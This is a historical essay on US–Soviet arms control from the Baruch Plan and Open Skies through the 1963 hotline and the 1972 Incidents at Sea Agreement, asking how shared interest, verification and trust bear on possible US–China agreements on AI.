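# Cold War arms control between distrustful superpowers, and what it implies for US–China agreements on AI

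## What arms control is and how deep the distrust ran

Arms control is agreed restraint between rivals on their weapons or military conduct. The United States and the Soviet Union practised it through much of the Cold War, although for most of that time each government expected the worst of the other. They set up an emergency line between their capitals, wrote rules for encounters between their warships at sea, capped their long-range missiles and, in 1987, agreed to abolish a whole class of missile.

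### Definition and basic terms

The standard definition of arms control comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Schelling and Halperin argued that the military relation between potential enemies "involves strong elements of mutual interest" as well as conflict. They listed three such interests: avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of war if it breaks out.

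None of these aims necessarily requires fewer weapons. Disarmament is the narrower idea of reducing or abolishing them. An emergency line between two leaders makes war less likely without removing any warheads, and *The Future of Arms Control*, also from 1961, leaves open whether armaments would fall at all. Henry Kissinger, then an academic and later US secretary of state, wanted both sides to build retaliatory forces that no surprise attack could destroy, because he thought stability mattered more than numbers. Donald Brennan, who edited a rival volume in 1961, held that control measures must remove more danger than they introduce, a test any government can apply to a proposal.

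Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with losses far greater than any possible gain. Henry A. Kissinger's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) explains that this takes the will to carry out the threat as well as the means, because the threat only works if the attacker believes it. When each side can destroy the other even after suffering the first blow, they are in mutual vulnerability, which strategists nicknamed MAD, for mutual assured destruction. Mutual vulnerability doesn't require parity, which means rough equality in the weapons or capabilities under negotiation, because a country can be vulnerable to a rival with far fewer weapons. In 1962 the United States was well ahead in nuclear arms, but according to an intelligence estimate that Kissinger cites, Soviet retaliation might have killed 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

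Monitoring is collecting information on what the other side does, and verification is using that information to judge whether it is keeping an agreement. For example, an analyst might count missile silos in a satellite photograph, and an official would then decide whether the count breaks a treaty limit. A state can monitor from outside with its own satellites, radars and seismometers, which diplomats call national technical means, or send people into the other side's facilities, which they call on-site inspection. Confidence-building measures, such as a hotline, advance notice of a military exercise or a code of conduct, reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons.

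### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In December 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Only the United States had the bomb. Its proposal to the commission grew out of a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as principal author. The committee wanted an international authority that would control all uranium and thorium mining, oversee nuclear research and production, inspect for secret weapons work and license peaceful uses (Summerscales, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, 2026). The plan relied on a physical bottleneck, because nobody can build an atomic bomb without the raw material, however much they know, and experts at the time thought uranium ore was rare.

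President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and veteran presidential adviser, to present the plan, and Baruch made it stricter. Acheson and Lilienthal had said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Baruch demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violators and wanted a simple majority to decide it. A majority vote would have removed the veto that the Soviet Union and the other permanent members of the UN Security Council could use to block any substantive resolution. The United States would begin to destroy its bombs only after the control system was in place. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch argued that the terror weapons create had never stopped anyone from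 using them, whereas deterrence later relied on that terror to prevent their use.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, abolishing the weapons first and setting up controls afterwards. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would go on building bombs in secret once the United States had given up its own. They had technical grounds for this fear. According to a paper for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, no realistic inspection system yet in sight could rule out secret production, and any nation with a civilian nuclear industry would be a short step from a bomb.

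Soviet leaders feared that the Baruch Plan would keep them in second place. It required them to admit inspectors and stop their own weapons work before the United States gave up its bombs. They also believed that the United States had an unfair advantage in the Security Council. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, publicly called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly.

Cables from Stalin's personal files, summarised in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that the Soviet position was more than a flat refusal. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within a month Stalin had approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. He gave up little by doing so, since he had ordered a crash programme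 to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945 and had no intention of stopping it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

The commission adopted its report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune dispatch reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Nothing came of it because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Oppenheimer dismissed the plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", which puts part of the blame on Washington, and the Soviets had shown cautious interest in the Acheson–Lilienthal version. But if Gromyko was right, gentler American terms would have changed little beyond the tone of the Soviet refusal. Gromyko was recalling in old age what a dead leader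 had thought, so the date of the crash programme is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

### Open Skies, 1955

By 1955 both countries had nuclear weapons, and both feared a surprise attack. On 21 July, at a summit in Geneva with Britain and France, President Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet delegates that each country give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments and let the other's aircraft photograph its territory as much as they liked. His *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (Eisenhower, 1955) also laid down a principle that American negotiators would repeat for decades: no agreement is "sound and reliable" unless inspection covers every part of it. He admitted that nobody had yet found an inspection method that could ensure nuclear weapons were eliminated, so his proposal, known as Open Skies, set no limits on arms. It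 was a confidence-building measure, which he presented as a beginning.

The proposal also had a self-interested purpose. Boulden (1990), in *Open Skies*, traces it to a panel of experts who met at the Quantico marine base in Virginia. They believed the United States led in most military areas but might lose that lead within five years, so they wanted an offer that would test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If it was not, the United States could start a major arms programme to stay ahead. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had doubts until he saw that the idea promised "drama and substance" at no risk to the United States.

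Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, told the meeting that the proposal seemed to have real merit. Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, who held the real power, rejected it at the buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded his reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev considered the plan little more than a way of gathering intelligence, and said it would not reduce armaments. In Eisenhower's memoirs, Khrushchev calls it a "bald espionage plot". Bohlen, the US ambassador to Moscow, drafted his note at the time, so his milder wording is safer to rely on, though the objection is the same in both accounts. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. The exchange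 did not help Eisenhower's case, because photographs taken for reassurance in peacetime could also be used to guide bombers if war came.

In the months that followed, Soviet officials also objected that the plan reduced no weapons and left out American bases in third countries. Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, that in countries so vast one could hide anything from a camera. That argument is hard to reconcile with the charge of espionage, since photographs that revealed nothing would pose no threat. Molotov offered to accept aerial photography, but only in the last stage of a disarmament agreement. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to urge priority for Open Skies, with the Soviet bloc voting against.

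In *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, Sergei Khrushchev recalls his father bringing home the American brochure for Open Skies. Its photographs, taken from six miles up, closed in on a city, then its houses, then a man reading a newspaper in a courtyard. The pictures convinced Nikita Khrushchev that American planes must never fly over Soviet territory. He feared that the West might be tempted to strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union really was, a reason no Soviet official could have stated aloud. This is family memory, but it fits the Quantico panel's own belief that the United States was ahead.

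Access good enough to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that the other side can exploit. Political scientists often call this the transparency–security trade-off, an idea that Lamberth and Scharre take from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. The trade-off affected the two superpowers unequally, and by 1946 they were already arguing over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, the United States was an open society with fewer secrets to protect, so it usually asked for inspection first and disarmament later, while the Soviets asked for disarmament first and inspection later, if ever.

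The United States later took its photographs without permission. On 4 July 1956 a U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet air defences, crossed into the Soviet Union for the first time. Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960, and a summit in Paris collapsed. The Office of the Historian notes that the two governments had planned to discuss an arms control or test ban treaty there. According to Summerscales, the deadlock over inspectors eventually eased because satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling could monitor nuclear activity from a distance.

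### Timeline, 1945–1991

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Stalin orders a crash bomb programme |
| 1946 | The Soviet Union refuses the Baruch Plan |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 1955 | The Soviet Union refuses Open Skies |
| 1960 | Soviet forces shoot down a U-2; the Paris summit collapses |
| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
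| 1963 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow; treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| 1968 | Treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons |
| 1972 | Biological weapons treaty; Incidents at Sea Agreement on naval encounters; first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), with a treaty limiting missile defences |
| 1979 | Second SALT treaty |
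| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |
| 1991 | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START); the Soviet Union dissolves |

### Three explanations

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on arms control in 1946 or 1955, but they signed many agreements from 1963 onwards. Scholars and officials have explained this change in three ways.

One answer is that rivals can share an interest in restraint, when both prefer restraint by both sides to restraint by neither, however much they oppose each other elsewhere. Schelling and Halperin built their definition on this, and Kissinger writes of "islands of shared interests" that the superpowers found even while racing for superiority. If this is the main cause, agreements should appear where both sides would be worse off without them, and some should survive with very little verification.

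Under Eisenhower's principle, arms control depends on the ability to check compliance. A government may want restraint and still refuse it for fear that the other side will cheat undetected. If the principle is right, the limits states accept should match what their sensors and inspectors can observe, and should broaden as the sensors improve.

The remaining candidate is trust, the belief that the other side will not exploit you when it could, held strongly enough that you accept the loss if you are wrong. Political scientists have since modeled it formally. Lamberth and Scharre write that arms control "requires coordination and trust among states". But they also find that states mostly keep agreements because they fear a rival will answer a violation in kind, which is closer to self-interest than to trust. A government that accepted real exposure to cheating it could neither detect nor punish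 would be clear evidence of trust.

The two refusals don't show which of these answers is right, because several obstacles were present at once. In 1946 Stalin wanted a bomb more than he wanted a world without one, no known inspection system could have caught a secret programme, and neither side believed the other's promises. Later agreements are better evidence because some were reached when one of these obstacles was present and another was not.

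Governments and scholars now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, because the United States and China lead in the technology and each fears the other will misuse it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) looks for lessons in the Baruch Plan, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for warnings of serious AI incidents. The three answers can be combined. A shared interest may lead rivals to negotiate, monitoring may catch large violations, and trust may then have to cover only the small ones that monitoring would miss.

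## The 1963 hotline and what leaders used it for

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. Their letters went through embassies and foreign ministries, whose staff had to encode, transmit, decode and translate them, and some took many hours to arrive. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* recounts that Kennedy's advisers at one point had contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended. Eight months later, in their first bilateral arms control agreement, the two governments agreed to connect their capitals directly.

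### From the Cuban crisis to the agreement

The idea of a hotline predated the Cuban Missile Crisis. Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor named Jess Gorkin suggested it to American officials in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). Gorkin raised it with both Khrushchev and Kennedy in 1960, and both were interested. By July 1962 each government had included a link between leaders in its draft treaty on general disarmament. The link was not set up then because the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest of its disarmament programme.

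On 12 December 1962 the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper on the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. It listed several measures that governments could adopt together or one at a time, including a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963, and the two sides signed an agreement on 20 June. Both governments had been interested in the idea before the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis frightened their leaders enough that they took this one small item out of the disarmament package and settled it separately.

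The hotline was also easier to agree on because it avoided the questions that had stalled other talks. In early 1963 the two sides were still arguing about inspectors for a nuclear test ban. A telegraph line limited no weapons, so it required no inspections and revealed no military secrets. Ten days before the signing, Kennedy said at American University that the two countries had a "mutually deep interest" in avoiding war, and that a direct line could prevent dangerous delays and misreadings. Of the three explanations for arms control, shared interest fits this agreement best, because the agreement involved no monitoring and made neither side vulnerable to the other.

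### How the line worked

The hotline was a pair of teleprinters. American officials first considered a telephone but came to fear that a leader speaking under pressure might lose his temper, phrase something badly or be mistranslated. Written messages would give both leaders time to think.

The hotline agreement, a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), sets out the technical rules in an annex. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and the receiving side translated the messages. Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinter equipment for its own alphabet, and the United States also sold the Soviet Union encoding machines. Each side made the coding tapes for its outgoing messages and gave copies to the other's embassy in its capital, so American tapes reached Moscow through the Soviet embassy in Washington.

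The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried technical traffic and served as a backup. The two governments split the cost of the cable and promised to keep the line working continuously. The line opened on 30 August 1963, and for almost four years operators exchanged little besides tests. The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a page on a specialist website, places the American terminal in the Pentagon, not the White House, and mentions New Year greetings as the only other messages in that period.

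In September 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which began working in 1978. A separate agreement on nuclear accidents, negotiated at the same time, called for them to use the line to notify each other of missile launches and other activities that might look like an attack. In July 1984 they agreed to add fax, so they could send images as well as text.

### The Six-Day War, June 1967

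The hotline's first real test came in the Middle East, where the Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria and the United States backed Israel. In May 1967 Moscow gave Egypt a false report that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border. Egypt then moved its army into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Although war was plainly coming, neither Moscow nor Washington used the hotline before Israel attacked on 5 June.

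On the morning of June 5, 1967, as the Six-Day War began, Soviet premier Aleksei Kosygin sent what the State Department's *Editorial Note* calls the hotline's first substantive message. He asked President Johnson to use his influence with Israel to stop the fighting. Johnson replied about an hour later that he would, and that he was backing action in the UN Security Council. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, which records the memories of Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, says the Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them because his first message was addressed to "Comrade Kosygin". American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier and followed their advice.

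On 6 June Kosygin called for an immediate ceasefire and a withdrawal behind the old armistice lines. The Soviet leadership had apparently settled this position overnight but took about ten hours to send it. Johnson complained in reply about Soviet press reports that American forces had joined in the fighting, and told Kosygin "you know where our carriers are". Soviet commanders checked with their ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed that no American planes had taken part. According to Simon and Simon, the charge then disappeared from the Soviet media, though Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported.

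Meanwhile the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, agreed to a simple ceasefire that did not require Israel to withdraw. Thompson recalled that the Americans were surprised and delighted, since they would probably have accepted a withdrawal clause. He believed that Fedorenko had conceded something Kosygin still wanted. Simon and Simon report that Fedorenko had new orders allowing him to accept a simple ceasefire if he could get nothing better. On either account, Soviet diplomats were too slow to keep up with the hotline, and the delay may have deprived their Arab allies of a better resolution. Kosygin then used the line to tell Johnson about the agreement, which Johnson already knew about.

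On 7 June Johnson and Kosygin each sent the other one message, mostly about the failing ceasefire. The next day Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American ship, USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. The US Sixth Fleet sent planes towards it, and Soviet observers could easily have taken them for an American intervention against Egypt. According to documents reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, Washington tried to prevent this by contacting the Soviets twice. A State Department official telephoned the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington at 10:15 a.m., and Johnson sent Kosygin a hotline message at 11:17. Kosygin first heard of the attack from Johnson's message, even though the telephone call came an hour earlier. Just over an hour after the message went out, Kosygin replied that he had passed the news to Egypt's President Nasser.

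Thompson thought this was exactly what the line was for, and said it made a big impression on the Russians. But Johnson's message was not the whole truth. He wrote that investigation was the "sole purpose" of the flight, but the fleet commander had sent armed planes and authorized their pilots to destroy attackers if necessary to protect the ship. The commander had also recalled the planes more than half an hour before the message left, which the White House may not have known. The message was still true on the point that mattered most to Moscow, that the planes were not on their way to fight Egypt.

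Neither side sent a message over the hotline on 9 June. The next morning, with Israeli troops advancing in Syria, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might act alone and that a clash could lead to "a grave catastrophe". He proposed telling Israel that unless it stopped within hours, "necessary actions will be taken, including military". According to the time stamps in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, Moscow transmitted this message at 8:48 a.m. Washington time and Johnson had a translation at 9:05. In 1962 a message might have taken most of a day. Each side wrote in its own language, so Thompson was able to check the Russian original to confirm that it included the word "military".

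Johnson sent a calm reply at 9:39. He wrote that Israel had promised a ceasefire and now said it believed the firing had stopped. Kosygin answered within minutes that his contacts in Damascus reported the opposite. Johnson's advisers privately suspected Kosygin was right, and Richard Helms, the CIA director, was trying to find out through friendly governments with embassies in Syria. At 10:58 Johnson asked Kosygin to confirm that he had pressed the Syrians to stop. Kosygin replied at 11:31 that he had just been in touch with Damascus, and set out his terms for a settlement. Johnson sent his last message at 11:58. By then the fighting was dying down, and televised proceedings at the Security Council had shown that Israel accepted the UN's ceasefire arrangements.

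During the same meeting, Johnson also ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms recalled, in Saunders's 1968 *Memorandum for the Record*, that Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, proposed the move while Johnson was out of the room and that Johnson approved it when he came back. Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow at once. McNamara later described the move as Johnson's decision to take a tough stance. In either version, Johnson used the fleet to threaten the Soviets while keeping his written messages polite.

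The hotline's contribution to the peaceful outcome is hard to judge. Washington had pressed Israel to stop before Kosygin's threat arrived, and Miller notes that Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop anyway. Kosygin could have made the same threat through an ambassador, but the reply would have taken longer, and he had spoken of acting within a few hours.

### What the Soviet leaders wanted from it

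Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union wanted peace in June 1967 or had stirred up the crisis on purpose. Simon and Simon find support for both views in the hotline messages. The exchange about the *Liberty* was cooperative, for example, while the ultimatum of 10 June was reckless whether or not Kosygin meant it.

Simon and Simon are most suspicious of the first message. It was vague, it contained nothing that couldn't have waited a few hours for an ordinary diplomat to deliver, and it mentioned only Israel and Egypt although Syria and Jordan were already fighting. Kosygin had also inspected the hotline equipment before the war and said it might soon be needed. They conclude that the Soviet leaders probably drafted the message in advance and sent it to gain time for the Arab armies. The evidence is circumstantial, and they concede that Moscow may simply not have known how the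 war was going, which would explain the vagueness just as well.

Simon and Simon conclude that Soviet leaders treated the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many, and used it to share information, state bargaining positions, shift blame and make threats. They also think it is poorly suited to negotiation, because short written messages between leaders cannot replace diplomats working out a text, and a fast exchange may be over before slower sources of information can help. On 10 June 1967, for instance, a KGB officer arranged to have lunch with an American official to find out how the US would react to Soviet intervention, but the leaders had finished their exchange by the time the two met.

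### 1973, 1979 and other crises

Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War. Scholars can readily access only the 1967 messages, and there is much less evidence for the other episodes.

| Crisis | Use of the hotline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-Day War, 1967 | 20 messages | Published texts with time stamps |
| North Korea's seizure of USS *Pueblo*, 1968 | Johnson's appeal of 25 January went through the US embassy in Moscow instead | Published telegram |
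| India–Pakistan war, 1971 | A US message meant to "keep up the pressure" | Henry Kissinger's memoirs |
| Arab–Israeli war, 1973 | Used, with no messages quoted | Official US history of the 1963 agreement |
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | A harsh protest from President Carter | Carter's own account |

Not every urgent message between the leaders went over the hotline. In the *Pueblo* case, Johnson's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1968) asked American diplomats to hand his appeal to the Soviet foreign minister. The official history establishes that the hotline was in use in 1973, but not which warnings it carried. It also credits the hotline with preventing a misunderstanding about American fleet movements in 1967 but omits Kosygin's ultimatum, so its account of the hotline is rather flattering.

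Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, in a message he called the toughest of his presidency. Soviet troops had already invaded, so there was no misunderstanding to clear up. Kissinger's 1971 message was even further from the hotline's original purpose, because he meant it to put more pressure on Moscow during a crisis.

### Does a hotline need trust?

A hotline provides no verification, and either leader can lie on it, threaten the other or ignore it, as both did in the weeks before the Six-Day War. According to one analysis of nuclear risk that Miller quotes, however, hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end" to want a way out of the crisis.

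Using the hotline required little trust, if trust means accepting a loss if you turn out to be wrong. In June 1967, the Soviets checked Johnson's denial with their own ships, Kosygin tested Johnson's assurances against reports from Damascus, and the Americans looked for outside confirmation of what was happening in Syria. Neither government had to relax its defenses to read a message. Each needed to believe only that the other would rather avoid a nuclear war, and it had good reason to, since the other also wanted to survive.

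Leaders still had reason to protect their reputation for honesty. On 10 June 1967 Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, told the Israeli ambassador that Washington had passed Israel's claim of a ceasefire on to Moscow. He warned that American credibility with the Russians would suffer if the claim was false. A leader who lies over the hotline may not be believed in the next crisis, when he is telling the truth. This risk gives him a selfish reason to be careful, but it is a weak restraint on a government that plans to attack and doesn't expect to need the line again.

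Schelling had hoped that direct communication would help leaders limit or end a nuclear war, but the hotline was most useful before fighting began. Desmond Ball, a specialist in nuclear command systems, concluded in 1991 that it would probably not survive a large nuclear exchange.

American critics objected to the hotline on other grounds. The Republican Party's 1964 platform accused the Democratic administration of accommodating communism without adequate safeguards, and of opening a hotline with an enemy before opening one with a friend. The first charge doesn't fit the hotline, which gave the Soviet Union nothing that needed safeguarding. As for the second, allies could already talk to Washington without fearing that a misread message would start a war between them. But allies did have some reason to worry, because, as Simon and Simon point out, two leaders who can settle matters in minutes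 may leave no time to consult the countries whose fate they are discussing. When Johnson and Kosygin bargained over a ceasefire between Israel and Syria on 10 June 1967, neither country was included in the hotline exchange.

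## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The hotline connected the two leaders, but a crisis could also start at sea, for instance when a pilot dived at a destroyer. On 25 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on how their warships and military aircraft should behave when they met on or over the high seas, the waters that belong to no country. The agreement did not limit weapons or provide for inspections. The two navies ran it through the naval officers at their embassies and a yearly meeting.

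### Collisions and mock attacks

In the early Cold War, most of the dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces were in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to take photographs and detect radars, and Soviet forces attacked them. American fighters shot down a Soviet passenger plane in July 1953. The historian David Winkler, quoted by the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), estimates that more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators died in such encounters between 1945 and 1960. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, cite a higher estimate of over 200 Americans alone. The most hazardous flights became rarer after 1960, when satellites took over some of the reconnaissance.

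The trouble then moved to the sea. The Soviet navy of the 1950s was a coastal force, and its first ships to follow the US fleet were spy vessels that looked like fishing trawlers. According to Winkler's account, summarised by McKinney (2019) in *Book Reviews*, they harassed American ships and came close to aircraft carriers to gather intelligence. There were collisions, but the spy vessels were unarmed, which limited how far a confrontation could escalate.

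By the late 1960s Admiral Sergei Gorshkov had built an ocean-going Soviet fleet, and its warships were meeting American ones at sea. In 1967, ships from the two navies scraped hulls in the Sea of Japan in what amounted to games of chicken. Crews aimed guns and missile launchers at each other and shone searchlights on each other's bridges, while aircraft made low passes. Officers could not always tell a mock attack from the start of a real one. Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* records two serious collisions between Soviet warships and American destroyers, in April 1970 and October 1971.

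Redden and Saunders argue that encounters at sea were more likely to escalate than the earlier ones in the air. The air incidents involved a few planes in known places, and ground controllers directed the pilots throughout, so someone had time to think. Ships gathered in larger numbers and could meet anywhere in the world. One collision might draw in other ships nearby before either government knew about it.

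Both navies worried about what a single commander might do. A Soviet interpreter said privately during the negotiations that his country's naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity or ship-handling skill for command. Winkler explains in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the American negotiators wanted to keep a captain's or aircrew's mistake from looking like an act of war at a tense moment.

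### The talks, 1968–1972

The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968. The Soviet Union delayed, then unexpectedly accepted in November 1970. Incidents had fallen sharply in late 1968 and stayed low through 1969, partly because American officials had made their concern known. They rose again in 1970, when more than 200 Soviet ships took part in the Okean exercise across several oceans.

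Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main reason Moscow accepted, though they concede that the evidence is too thin to weigh the reasons exactly. The interpreter privately attributed the decision to worry about young captains, but that is a single remark. Soviet intelligence ships and long-range aircraft had also begun to patrol off both American coasts, where US forces could harass them as easily as Soviet forces harassed American ships. Rules of conduct would mostly have protected American intelligence gathering in 1960, but would have protected both sides' by 1970. The Soviet merchant fleet had grown too, and the navy could not protect it everywhere. Relations were also improving more generally under détente.

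American officials prepared for the talks with more than safety in mind. Before the first round, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study of the issues, with particular attention to the military and intelligence factors. John Warner, the under secretary of the navy, led the American delegation to Moscow in October 1971. That same week, the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit the Soviet Union the following May.

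In the first round, the heads of the two delegations signed a provisional understanding that met all the major American objectives, according to a draft report to Nixon included in a memo by Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*. This was partly because the Soviet side had agreed to postpone the subjects Warner had no authority to discuss, mainly encounters between aircraft. Warner expected Moscow to withhold final approval until it got something on those subjects in a second round. Sonnenfeldt, who worked for Henry Kissinger at the White House, thought a formal agreement was probably in the American interest, but he first wanted another study to make sure that the American position protected military operations and intelligence work.

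Kissinger (1971) ordered that study a week later in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*. He asked what Moscow was likely to want regarding American aircraft flying near Soviet aircraft and ships, and whether the result should be an understanding between the two navies or an agreement between governments. Nixon issued a decision on the talks on 11 February 1972, according to a list of presidential directives published by the Federation of American Scientists.

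The second round took place in Washington in May 1972, days before the summit. Warner, by then secretary of the navy, signed the agreement in Moscow with Gorshkov. The agreement got less attention than the limits on strategic weapons that the leaders signed there. Smith notes that the negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions, and he credits this to naval staffs holding a practical discussion away from political attention. The three and a half years of waiting and preparation before the first session also helped.

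### Fixed distances and submarines

The Soviet delegation wanted the agreement to set numerical limits on how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. The US Navy refused and insisted on general rules of good seamanship. According to the historian Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way, with a promise that the two sides could return to the question.

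A fixed distance would have given both navies the same test for a violation, whereas a general rule leaves each captain to judge what is safe. A fixed distance would also have kept American ships and aircraft further from the Soviet forces they wanted to observe. That may be why Washington resisted it, since American officials stressed intelligence gathering in internal papers.

Moss argues that the case for fixed distances has since grown stronger. Radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure, and crews can watch a ship from much further away with modern sensors. American rules of engagement require a commander to defend his ship against a clear show of hostile intent, and a fast, low pass by an attack aircraft leaves him very little time to judge whether it is hostile. Russian officials were still asking for fixed distances in 2016 and 2017.

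The agreement also has no rules for encounters between submarines. Smith says the United States insisted on this omission, probably because submarines depend on staying hidden, and a rule about how close two of them may come would be hard to apply without revealing where they were. The agreement covered only the high seas, so ships had no agreed rules to follow in waters that one side claimed as its own. This gap led to collisions in 1988.

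### Rules, signals and reports

The rules of conduct, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises, dealt with specific kinds of harassment.

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ships manoeuvring near each other | Take steps to avoid collision and use accepted international signals |
| A fleet sailing in formation | Do not interfere with the formation |
| Areas of heavy sea traffic | Avoid manoeuvres there |
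| Watching the other side's ships | Keep a safe distance and do not embarrass or endanger them |
| Weapons and lights | No mock attacks, no launching of objects towards ships, no lights on their bridges |
| Submarines on exercise | Inform ships nearby |
| Aircraft near ships or other aircraft | Approach with the greatest caution; no mock attacks, no aerobatics over ships, no dropping of hazardous objects |

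The agreement also instructed commanders to "observe strictly the letter and spirit" of the international collision regulations, as quoted in a paper published by JIIA, a Japanese research institute. Those regulations already applied to both navies. The new signals were more useful because they gave captains who shared no language an agreed way to communicate by flag.

Each side promised to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of any planned activity that might endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test over the ocean. After an incident, complaints went through the naval attachés, the officers who represent their navy at an embassy, instead of through the foreign ministries. Delegations from the two navies met once a year to review the incidents.

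The agreement worked without inspectors because the harassed crew saw any violation firsthand. Each navy could also easily retaliate in kind the next time a ship or aircraft from the other side came close. This made conduct at sea a much easier subject for two distrustful governments to agree on than hidden weapons.

The first annual review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. Vice Admiral John "Blackie" Weinel, who led the American delegation, told its members to listen as much as they talked, take no interest in secrets and be completely honest. The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie*, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, and Weinel replied that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev then ordered breakfast, and for the rest of the visit he told people what an honest man Weinel was.

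The review produced a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, in which each side promised not to make mock attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. This mattered to the Soviet Union, whose merchant fleet had outgrown its naval protection.

Alekseyev's joke about honesty involved little trust, because Soviet crews would have noticed at once if the Americans had resumed mock attacks. Friendly relations helped more modestly, since officers find it easier to discuss what their own ships did wrong when they don't expect a lecture or an intelligence operation.

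### Complaints in a worsening relationship

According to the abstract of Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, the agreement passed its first major test during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. Several quiet years followed, but the reviews became harder after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

In April 1980 the US Navy sent a landing ship, USS *Harlan County*, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. American officials counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents before the end of the month. They protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against it. He said that Moscow might claim the Americans had broken the agreement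 and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations.

Cifrino won the argument. The delegation went to Moscow and raised the *Harlan County* complaints but declined the lavish outings that had been part of earlier visits. The Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

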